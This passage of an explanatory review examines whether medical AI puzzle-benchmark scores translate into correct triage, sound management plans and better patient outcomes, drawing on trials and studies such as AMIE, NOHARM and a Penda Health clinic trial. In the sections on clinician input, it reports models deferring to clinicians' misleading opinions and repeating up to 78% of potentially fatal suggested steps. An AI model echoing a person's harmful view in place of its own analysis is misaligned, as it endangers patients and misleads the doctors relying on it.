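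How often a model is found to under-triage also depends on how researchers ask the question and mark the answer. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 cases to six general-purpose models in several formats. The table shows how often the models under-triaged the two emergency conditions.

| Format | Emergencies under-triaged |
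|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer as one of four letters | 17% |
| Case rewritten as a patient's message, answer in free text | 50% |
| Same message, answer as one of four letters | 21% |

Every free-text answer marked as too low in urgency was graded as advising care within 24 to 48 hours. But most of these answers had told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. The four-point scale has no category for "today", so the graders had to round this advice down. Across all 60 cases, the advice in 60% of the free-text answers depended on something the patient still had to check or report.

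A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers rated 20 of 23 as safe and often disagreed with the reference answers. For example, the physician did not think an asthma patient who could still speak in full sentences necessarily needed to go to the emergency department. Part of the measured failure therefore reflects disagreement between doctors about the right level of care. This kind of disagreement is harder to settle than one about what disease a patient had, which a biopsy can resolve, because no test can show afterwards exactly how soon someone should have been seen.

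These objections weaken the 52% figure but don't remove the problem. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and only one physician reviewed the answers. The format is also an unlikely explanation for the ketoacidosis responses, because the tool answered "emergency department" in the same format when it had less information.

Another result suggests that models confuse how serious a disease is with how soon the patient needs care. Fraile Navarro and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt to consider the two separately before answering. The share of cases in which GPT-5.3 Instant chose an acceptable level of care rose from 81.7% to 90.0%, and GPT-5.4's share rose from 80.8% to 88.3%. The new scores were the highest in the study, but each comes from a single run.

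Chatbots made a similar mistake with psychiatric emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that they under-triaged only 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%), each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Their explanations often recognised the facts that made the case an emergency, that the person had deteriorated severely or could no longer keep themselves safe, but the chatbots recommended the slower assessment because the person was not actively suicidal or violent.

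### When members of the public have to choose

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* measured naming the condition separately from choosing the level of care, first for three models alone and then for people using them. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. The 1,298 participants worked through scenarios as if they were the patient at home, using either one of the models or whatever they would normally use.

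| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using these models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

Naming a condition was the easier task to pass, because any condition on the doctors' list counted as correct, while only one of five levels of care did. The gap between the two columns is therefore not a fair measure of the difference in skill. The ranking of the models is more informative. Llama 3 was the best at naming conditions and the worst at choosing the level of care, so a buyer who chose among the models by diagnostic accuracy would have picked the one that gave the worst advice on where to seek care. With three models and ten scenarios, this result could easily be due to chance.

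Participants who used their own methods, mostly web searches, had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than those who used a model. But the two groups chose the right level of care about equally often.

In conversations with users, the models' replies included a relevant condition roughly 66% to 73% of the time, well below the scores they achieved with the whole scenario. Users often left that condition out of their final answer. The advice could also depend on small differences in wording. Two users described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

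### Marking the whole plan

The best-known evidence that AI can manage patients, and not only diagnose them, comes from five written cases in the o1 study. Each case is based on a real patient and comes with a series of questions about what to do next. In the published version, o1-preview earned a median of 89% of the available points, compared with 86% in the preprint by Brodeur and colleagues. In an earlier study of the same cases, doctors earned 34% with conventional resources and 41% with GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone earned 42%.

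A lead of about 50 points over doctors is larger than most of the leads on puzzles, but the marking scheme may account for some of it. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique by allenlimd submitted to *Science*, points out that most questions in the example scheme reward long lists. One question, about a patient who is losing weight, offers 19 points across 22 items and deducts nothing for unnecessary tests, so a doctor who orders only the few tests that matter will score badly. Ordering a CT scan of the abdomen earns one point, the same as asking whether the patient can afford food.

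The critique finds a similar weakness in how the researchers scored test plans for the case conferences. For a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy. Two physicians still rated the plan "helpful", one step below the top score. In practice, each of those tests could cause pain, delay or a false alarm.

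Long lists probably don't explain all of o1-preview's lead, because GPT-4 also tends to write at length and scored less than half as much under the same scheme. The comparison with doctors is less reliable than the one between models, because the doctors took part in a separate study with different graders.

NOHARM is a better check because it penalises bad advice as well as missing advice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions on a nine-point scale from clearly harmful to clearly needed. A plan's score combines the share of its recommendations that were appropriate with the share of all appropriate actions that it included, and errors that could do serious harm count for more.

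Wu and colleagues had 101 generalist physicians write plans for these cases, with and without AI. Access to AI improved their plans, but the physicians still scored below the leading models working alone. They exchanged fewer than two messages with the AI on average and often left out its good suggestions. This supports the view that models now write better plans than generalists for written cases, even under a scoring scheme that penalizes harmful excess.

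The scheme penalizes waste less heavily because the specialists rated only medical harm to the patient, not cost. An expensive scan of doubtful value would therefore lose few points. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a physician might arrange without recording them.

In AMIE's clinic study, the evaluators who had judged the lists of diagnoses found no significant difference between AMIE's plans and the clinicians' in appropriateness (p = 0.1) or safety (p = 1.0). But they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004). The clinicians might have borrowed from AMIE's diagnoses, but not from its plans, which they never saw.

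The clinicians' advantage in practicality is not surprising, since they had examined the patients and knew what their own clinic could easily arrange. It is still relevant to puzzle scores, because a discussant at a case conference names the test that would settle the diagnosis without having to consider whether the patient can afford it or get to it. Brodeur and colleagues excluded emergencies, so the safety result provides little evidence of whether AMIE would recognise one.

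An earlier version of AMIE had done better in simulated care. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025) compared it with 21 primary care physicians in 100 scenarios. Each scenario had three text-chat visits about two days apart, with an actor playing the patient, and AMIE had to adjust its plan as new results arrived. Specialists judged AMIE's management at least about as good as the physicians' overall, and rated its choice of tests and treatments as more precise and closer to clinical guidelines.

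The test suited AMIE because the researchers built the scenarios around British clinical guidance, and AMIE had a component that searched 627 guideline documents and drafted several plans before merging them. That is a sensible way to build a medical adviser, but matching a guideline is easier when the scenario was written to fit one. The version in the clinic ran on a newer model with a different design, so comparing the two studies cannot show how much of the difference in results comes from using real patients. Both studies found AMIE's plans medically sound, but only the clinic study tested whether they were practical.

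### Whether diagnosis and management improve together

o1-preview did better than GPT-4 on the shared case conferences and on the management cases. A large advance in a model's general ability will probably improve both diagnosis and management. But one pair of models cannot establish how reliably the two skills improve together, and these models showed no clear difference on cannot-miss diagnoses.

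The link looks weaker among models of similar strength. The three models that members of the public used ranked in nearly opposite order on naming the disease and on choosing care. In the tests by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, GPT-5.4 at maximum reasoning did no better than GPT-5.3 Instant with the original triage prompt. Given the instruction about seriousness and urgency, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 86.7% without extended reasoning and 81.7% with it. The difference is only three cases in a single run, but it gives no sign that the longer reasoning behind recent gains on puzzles also improves triage.

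Wu and colleagues tested a much wider range of models and describe progress in complex management as inconsistent. They consider it unclear whether gains in medical knowledge lead to safe management. Medical tools that search clinical sources before answering had the lowest rates of severe error, lower than the strongest general-purpose models. Having one model review another's plan also helped, as long as the final reviewer was a strong model.

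Some safeguards act on the plan directly. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) gave 21 models misleading reasoning from a clinician and measured separately whether they kept the right diagnosis and whether they repeated the clinician's harmful suggestions. Keeping only the steps that a model proposed consistently across repeated answers reduced the number of harmful steps. For 10 models, this filter would have removed every step that could lead to death.

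Some simple arithmetic helps to explain why better diagnosis can improve plans a lot in one setting and hardly at all in another:

right plans = (share diagnosed correctly × right plans among them) + (share misdiagnosed × right plans among them)

Suppose a system chooses the right plan for 80% of the patients it diagnoses correctly, and its diagnostic accuracy rises from 60% to 90%. For callers with severe chest pain, the right plan is almost always to send an ambulance, so the system might still choose correctly for 75% of those it misdiagnoses. The share of patients given the right plan would then rise only from 78% to 79.5%.

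For patients like the sheep farmer, the diagnosis matters far more. Q fever endocarditis needs long treatment with particular antibiotics, and a doctor who thinks the farmer has lymphoma will not prescribe them. If the system gets the plan right for only 5% of the patients it misdiagnoses, the same improvement in diagnosis raises the share of right plans from 50% to 72.5%. Editors choose many cases in which the right treatment depends on finding the diagnosis, so progress on puzzles should improve care most for patients who resemble those cases. It may change very little for someone with a cough or a sore back, whose treatment would often be the same under several diagnoses.

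## From a correct diagnosis to patient benefit

Good advice improves a patient's health only if it leads the doctor to change the treatment and if the new treatment works better than the original one would have. Radiologists faced a similar problem when hospitals had to decide whether better scans made patients healthier, and their way of sorting the evidence also works for AI.

### Six levels of efficacy

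*The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (Fryback and Thornbury, 1991) sorts the evidence for a scan into six levels. The table adds what each level would mean for a diagnostic AI system.

| Level | For a scan | For a diagnostic AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical quality | The image is clear | The system runs reliably and reads the whole record |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | Readings of the image are correct | Its diagnoses are correct |
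| 3. Diagnostic thinking | The doctor's opinion changes | The doctor's opinion changes |
| 4. Management plan | The doctor orders different tests or treatment | The doctor orders different tests or treatment |
| 5. Patient outcomes | Patients live longer or feel better | Patients live longer or feel better |
| 6. Society | The benefits justify the costs | The benefits justify the costs |

Success at one level is necessary but not sufficient for success at the levels above it. For example, a very accurate scan is useless at level 3 if it only confirms what every doctor already thought.

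Puzzle scores measure only part of level 2, which also includes specificity and concerns the patients a clinic actually sees. A system with a mediocre puzzle score could therefore still help a clinic if it were accurate on that clinic's own patients.

### What a thousand visits might gain

An invented example shows how much can be lost between level 2 and level 5. In 1,000 clinic visits, usual care misses 50 diagnoses. An AI system reads the notes and identifies 30 of the missed diagnoses. Doctors act on 15 of these alerts, and treatment changes the outcome for five of those 15 patients. Among the other 950 visits, the system raises 38 wrong alerts, which lead to 19 needless work-ups.

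The number of patients who benefit is a product:

1,000 visits × 5% missed × 60% named × 50% acted on × 33% helped by treatment = 5

Because the factors multiply, a 10% relative increase in any of them increases the benefit by 10%. But some factors are further below 100% than others, so they can increase more. The next table shows the effect of raising each factor to 100% while the others stay the same.

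| Factor | In the example | Patients helped if it were 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Missed diagnoses that the system names | 60% | 8.3 |
| Correct alerts that doctors act on | 50% | 10 |
| Those patients whose outcome treatment changes | 33% | 15 |

Making the system's diagnoses perfectly accurate would help fewer additional patients than getting doctors to act on every correct alert it already gives. Better treatment could help the most, but a developer has little control over treatment, except by finding diseases early enough for it to work.

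Whether the system is worth having depends most on the share of diagnoses that usual care misses. Suppose a better clinic misses only ten in 1,000, and everything else stays the same. The system then helps one patient but still causes about 20 needless work-ups, because nearly all the clinic's patients can receive a wrong alert. Needless work-ups per patient helped rise from about four to 20.

In the original clinic, the system does more good than harm only if the average needless work-up causes less than about a quarter of the harm that each changed outcome prevents. That is easily true if the work-up is a blood test and the changed outcome is a life saved, but it may not be if the work-up is a biopsy and the patient only recovers a few days sooner.

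Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many of doctors' missed diagnoses a system could correct. Suppose a system correctly diagnoses 912 of the 950 patients whom doctors also get right and 30 of the 50 whom they miss, for a total of 942 out of 1,000. Another system could reach the same total by correctly diagnosing 942 of the 950 and none of the 50, but it could not correct any of the missed diagnoses.

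### Which diagnoses doctors miss

The system's accuracy therefore matters most on the cases that doctors get wrong. In *Types and origins of diagnostic errors in primary care settings*, Singh and colleagues (2013) looked for such cases in the records of two US health systems. Among primary care visits that led to an unplanned hospital admission or another visit within two weeks, they found 190 diagnostic errors involving 68 conditions.

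The conditions doctors missed most often were common ones. Pneumonia accounted for 6.7% of the errors, worsening heart failure for 5.7%, acute kidney failure and cancer for 5.3% each, and urinary infections for 4.8%. The method is more likely to detect missed illnesses that get worse quickly, so it probably undercounts slower ones such as cancer.

*Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker et al., 2023) estimated that about 795,000 Americans a year die or suffer permanent disability after a diagnostic error, with a plausible range from 598,000 to just over a million. For each of several dangerous diseases, the study multiplied the number of new cases by the share that doctors miss and by the share of missed cases that end in serious harm, then extrapolated to all diseases. Stroke, sepsis, pneumonia, blood clots in the veins or lungs, and lung cancer together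 accounted for 39% of the harm.

The total is uncertain because it depends on error rates from many separate studies. Those rates vary widely by disease. Doctors missed only about 1.5% of heart attacks but 62% of spinal abscesses, which are much rarer. Patients with rare diseases are often more likely to be misdiagnosed, but misdiagnosis of common dangerous diseases still causes much of the harm because so many people have them.

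A defender of puzzle scores can reply that the cases doctors miss are more like puzzles than the average visit is. Doctors rarely miss a bladder infection with textbook symptoms, but they do miss diseases with few or misleading signs, which are also the kind of case journal editors look for.

We can work out how far this reply holds by using the invented clinic from the earlier comparison of Systems A and B. Multiplying the physician's error rate for each kind of case by how often the clinic sees that kind gives the mix of cases the physician misses.

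| | Share of visits | Share of the physician's misses | Share of puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, typical | 80% | 41% | 5% |
| Common, atypical | 15% | 38% | 20% |
| Dangerous mimic | 4% | 10% | 15% |
| Rare | 1% | 10% | 60% |

The reply is partly right. Rare diseases account for ten times as large a share of the physician's misses as of all visits, but a far smaller share than they do of the puzzles. If both systems are as accurate on missed cases as on other cases of the same kind, A gets 76% of the physician's misses right and B gets 82%. B's lead shrinks from 13 percentage points to six, but B is still the better choice despite its lower puzzle score.

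Missed cases also differ from puzzles in what the record contains. In 79% of the errors Singh and colleagues studied, something went wrong during the visit, most often with the choice of tests, the medical history or the physical examination. A case conference begins after doctors have done these things well. When a doctor never listened to the patient's chest, the notes don't mention the crackles that would suggest pneumonia, and a system that reads only the notes has to detect that something is missing.

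Some errors also occurred after the visit, when nobody followed up on an abnormal result or a referral. An AI system might prevent these errors by tracking results, which doesn't require skill at solving diagnostic puzzles.

The best test set for this purpose would consist of cases that doctors missed, with the notes as they stood at the first visit. Researchers often remove such cases, as MIRA did, because the early records look unreliable.

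### When doctors get advice on a written case

Level 3 concerns whether advice improves a doctor's own diagnosis. In a 2024 randomised trial, Goh and colleagues gave 50 US physicians up to six written cases to work through in an hour. All of them could use their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders marked each physician's list of diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

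The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. The scores measure the quality of the written reasoning, so GPT-4 did not necessarily name the right disease in 92% of cases.

The doctors had access to GPT-4, which diagnosed better than they did, but it barely helped them. They may have trusted their own view when they disagreed with the model. They may also have used it badly, since the researchers had written a careful prompt for the model's solo attempt but had given the doctors no training. GPT-4 is now old, but a more accurate model would not necessarily solve either problem.

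A more recent trial also found no gain in accuracy, but for a different reason. RheumNow's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes the ALLIANCE trial, in which Johannes Knitza and colleagues tested Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis. Eighty-two physicians, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, worked through three cases from published reports. One case described a 61-year-old man with ringing in the ears, hearing loss, joint pain and red eyes, who had Cogan syndrome, a rare inflammatory disease.

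The physicians first made a diagnosis without help. Top-1 accuracy then rose from 22.2% to 33.3% among those who consulted Prof. Valmed, and from 23.3% to 35.0% among those who used conventional search tools, according to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026).

Prof. Valmed working alone also scored 33.3%. In Goh and colleagues' trial, doctors did not benefit from a system that outperformed them. In ALLIANCE, the system was no better than a doctor with a search engine, so even complete trust in it would not have improved accuracy. The ALLIANCE result is therefore weak evidence about what a stronger system could do.

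The AI group finished faster, taking 94 seconds per case compared with 206. If that held in a clinic, it could free up time for other patients, a benefit that accuracy scores don't measure. But the physicians' average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, while only 33% of their diagnoses were right. A doctor who is too sure of a wrong diagnosis may not order the test that would correct it.

### How doctors and systems influence each other

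Doctors' opinions also change what a system recommends. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* measured this on 61 NEJM cases. Each model received each case twice, first by itself and then with a clinician's list of diagnoses and proposed next steps. Its instructions were to do its own analysis.

When the clinician's list included the right diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of that gain must be copying, since the list already contained the answer. When the list left out the right diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by almost 30 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's rate on its high reasoning setting did not fall.

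More reasoning improved both GPT-5's accuracy and its resistance to bad advice. Without reasoning, it included the right diagnosis in 75.5% of cases on its own, and its score fell by 10.4 points when it was given the misleading list. With more reasoning, its score on its own rose to as much as 82.5%, and the drop shrank to between 1.7 and 4.4 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no such pattern, so a higher puzzle score does not reliably come with greater resistance to bad advice.

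This effect matters for the 50 patients in the invented clinic whose diagnosis usual care misses, because each patient's doctor is mistaken and may have written the mistaken opinion in the notes. A system's accuracy after reading such an opinion is therefore a better guide than its accuracy on a neutral case description to how many of the 50 it will diagnose correctly.

The models also repeated dangerous suggestions, including an average of 32% of the misleading next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 78% of these steps, GPT-5 on its high setting 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro on its high setting 11%.

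When a diagnostic system tends to copy the doctor's opinion, its agreement is weaker evidence that the diagnosis is right. Suppose a doctor's first diagnosis is right 70% of the time. An independent system agrees with 80% of the doctor's right diagnoses and 10% of the wrong ones, so when the two agree, the diagnosis is right about 95% of the time. Now suppose the system sees the doctor's opinion first, and as a result agrees with 95% of the right diagnoses and 50% of the wrong ones. When the two agree, the diagnosis is then right only about 82% of the time, but the doctor may feel just as confident.

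One precaution is to get the system's answer before telling it what the doctor thinks. When that isn't practical, it may help to say that the doctor is unsure. In the study, misleading opinions made GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash less accurate. Prompts that said the doctor was unsure restored the lost accuracy and kept the benefit of good opinions.

### Trials in clinics and emergency departments

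Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tested its AI Consult tool, built on GPT-4o, at several of the six levels. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. The tool processes what the officer types into the patient's record and comments on the diagnosis and treatment without being asked. It shows a red alert when it flags something as possibly wrong or harmful.

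*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared about 40,000 visits with and without the tool. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when officers had access to it. Penda's older software gave fixed reminders for some common conditions, which improved compliance with specific guidelines but could not cover the range of problems that officers see.

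*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then measured patients' health in a trial that randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. The main analysis covered 9,347 patients, about 60% of whom had a fever or an infection. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

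The table shows the main results. An adjusted odds ratio below 1 means the event was less common with AI, after allowing for differences between clinics and between officers.

| | With AI | Without AI | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.77 (0.30–1.94) |
| Correct antibiotic use in patients with fever | 42% | 46% | 0.86 (0.48–1.55) |
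| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 4.7% | 5.5% | 0.85 (0.67–1.08) |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | – | – | 1.74 (1.28–2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | – | – | 1.71 (1.25–2.34) |

In the first row, treatment failed slightly more often with AI, but the adjusted figure favours AI. This is probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other group. If treatment fails more often at that clinic with or without AI, its patients would raise the AI group's overall failure rate even if the tool helped them. The estimates for individual clinics favoured AI at 14 of the 16.

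The adjusted result corresponds to five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, but the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more. So the trial did not show that the tool improved patients' health, though it did not rule out a modest benefit.

A reduction of five failures per 1,000 patients, the same as in the invented example, is hard to detect. A trial would need about 22,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20 failures per 1,000 to 15, even if researchers could assign each patient separately. It would need more if they assigned patients in groups by clinical officer. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare events such as death could take more than 100,000 patients.

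The tool clearly improved the notes, and the experts judged the diagnoses and plans in them to be better. Some of that improvement may reflect better writing more than better care, because officers with the tool also wrote fuller notes, and reviewers can more easily approve a decision that the note explains. This could also explain some of the fall in errors in the earlier study.

Another reason for the small effect on health is that treatment succeeded for about 98% of patients in both groups. Many would have recovered even with the wrong diagnosis. Penda also audits its officers' work and gives them feedback, so they may have had less to learn from the tool than officers elsewhere.

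Officers also did not act on much of the tool's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases with red alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in the rest. The experts thought the officers' decision about whether to follow it was justified in only 28.4%.

The trial did find one financial benefit. Antibiotic costs fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the language model cost four cents. Agweyu and colleagues caution that counting all of the tool's costs could change the balance.

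Doctors may also stop using a tool. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*, published in *Nature Medicine*, describes a four-week pilot of a system called SHAKED in a large emergency department. The system was available in one of two parallel units, which together treated 1,138 patients. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, reports that reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate. Yet doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and the average stay was 4.9 hours in both units.

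Yesil attributes the decline in use over four weeks to tiredness, because the odds that a doctor would open the system fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. Tiredness can explain lower use at the end of a shift, but not a decline over four weeks unless shifts also got longer. Doctors may have lost interest as the novelty wore off, or concluded that most patients didn't need it. They were much more likely to use it for radiology consultations, which suggests that they still found it useful for some decisions.

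If use falls by more than half, the benefit in the invented clinic could fall by about the same proportion, however accurate the system is. It could fall less if doctors keep using the system for the patients they are most likely to misdiagnose. But overconfident doctors don't know which patients those are, so they may not consult the system in the cases where it could help. Penda's tool avoids this problem by commenting on every visit, but this causes more interruptions.

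### The harm from false alarms

A list of possible diagnoses can harm a patient even when it includes the right one. In the clinic study of AMIE, the chatbot showed patients its suggestions before they saw a clinician. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that one clinician thought a patient had become more anxious because the list included lymphoma. According to Libnanews (2026), the clinician rated the episode somewhat harmful.

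This was the only such rating among the 44 questionnaires from clinicians who had read AMIE's report before the visit. In interviews, clinicians also told Brodeur and colleagues that using AMIE had made patients less anxious by giving them a clearer understanding of their problem. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients ended up more or less worried overall.

The episode does show that getting a good puzzle score can conflict with having a good conversation. Because top-10 accuracy ignores false alarms, a system can raise its score by listing lymphoma even for patients whose swollen glands probably come from a cold. A seven-item list that includes the patient's one disease also has six wrong answers. A doctor might consider lymphoma but see no reason to mention it yet, and decide to check the gland again in two weeks.

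False alarms also take up doctors' time. Researchers at Dartmouth Health, a rural health system in New Hampshire, compared AI-drafted replies to patients' messages with the replies clinicians had sent. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), the study drew on 146,000 conversations with 10,105 patients. Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026) reports that all six models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, introduced errors and tended to over-diagnose and over-treat.

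Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, said that clinicians usually ask a question first, such as when the pain started, while the models tended to go straight to its cause. Going straight to the cause suits case conferences, where the reader can't get more information and must commit to an answer, but the best reply to a patient's message is often a question.

The researchers found that correcting a draft could take longer than writing a reply from scratch. One of them, the family physician Tim Burdick, said he received roughly 500 messages a week. If drafts raised false alarms about 4% of the time, as in the invented system, a doctor with that workload would have to catch about 20 a week. A tired doctor who missed one could send a healthy patient for tests.

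### The argument for leaving the doctor out

If doctors ignore good advice and pass on bad opinions, patients might do better without them. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, made this case in *JAMA* in August 2026 with Abe Baker-Butler, Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) gives the essay's title as *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best in Medical Care?*

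The essay is an opinion piece and reports no new trial. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the essay argues that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. It predicts that AI working alone will probably be ready for some, and perhaps many, of these tasks by 2030. According to Advisory Board (2026), the essay also predicts that AI alone will provide better care than doctors alone or doctors with AI, but only for the cognitive parts of medicine.

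Some of the evidence cited for better patient care comes from the same kinds of tests as puzzle scores. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists AMIE's results in simulated exams, o3's diagnoses of complex cases and the performance of an AI "diagnostic orchestrator". These results are at level 2, or at level 4 in simulations, but a claim of better patient care is at level 5.

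A stronger argument in the essay is the finding that doctors add little to a good system. Goh and colleagues' trial supports this for written cases, and the experts' assessment of Penda's red alerts suggests that officers often rejected sound advice. In the invented clinic, acting on every alert would raise the number of patients helped from five to ten.

But removing the doctor would also double the needless work-ups, from 19 to 38, because the doctors had been rejecting wrong alerts as well as right ones. It improves the balance only if doctors reject good advice more often than bad. Experts judged that 42 of 1,000 Penda alerts contained advice that was at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and without an officer to reject it, that advice would have reached the patient. The system also relied on an officer to examine the patient and type in the findings, so the trial did not test what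 the system could have done alone.

The American Medical Association (AMA) objects on different grounds. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that doctors have to remain involved because health care means caring for people, and that simply performing a diagnostic test isn't practicing medicine. He also doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department.

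Whyte is right that diagnosis is only part of a doctor's work, but the essay's claim is limited to cognitive tasks, and patients' preferences don't show which form of care keeps more of them alive. Both sides also have something to gain. Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist and Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which provides medical care with AI, while the AMA represents doctors. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* quotes a critic who called the essay "basically an ad in editorial clothing".

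Testing the essay's claim would require a trial that randomly assigns patients with the same complaints to AI alone, a doctor alone, or a doctor with AI, and follows their health. Researchers could begin with minor problems where mistakes are easy to correct, such as uncomplicated urinary infections, with a doctor ready to step in. They would need to count needless tests and missed emergencies as well as cures, and include enough patients to detect a difference of a few per 1,000.
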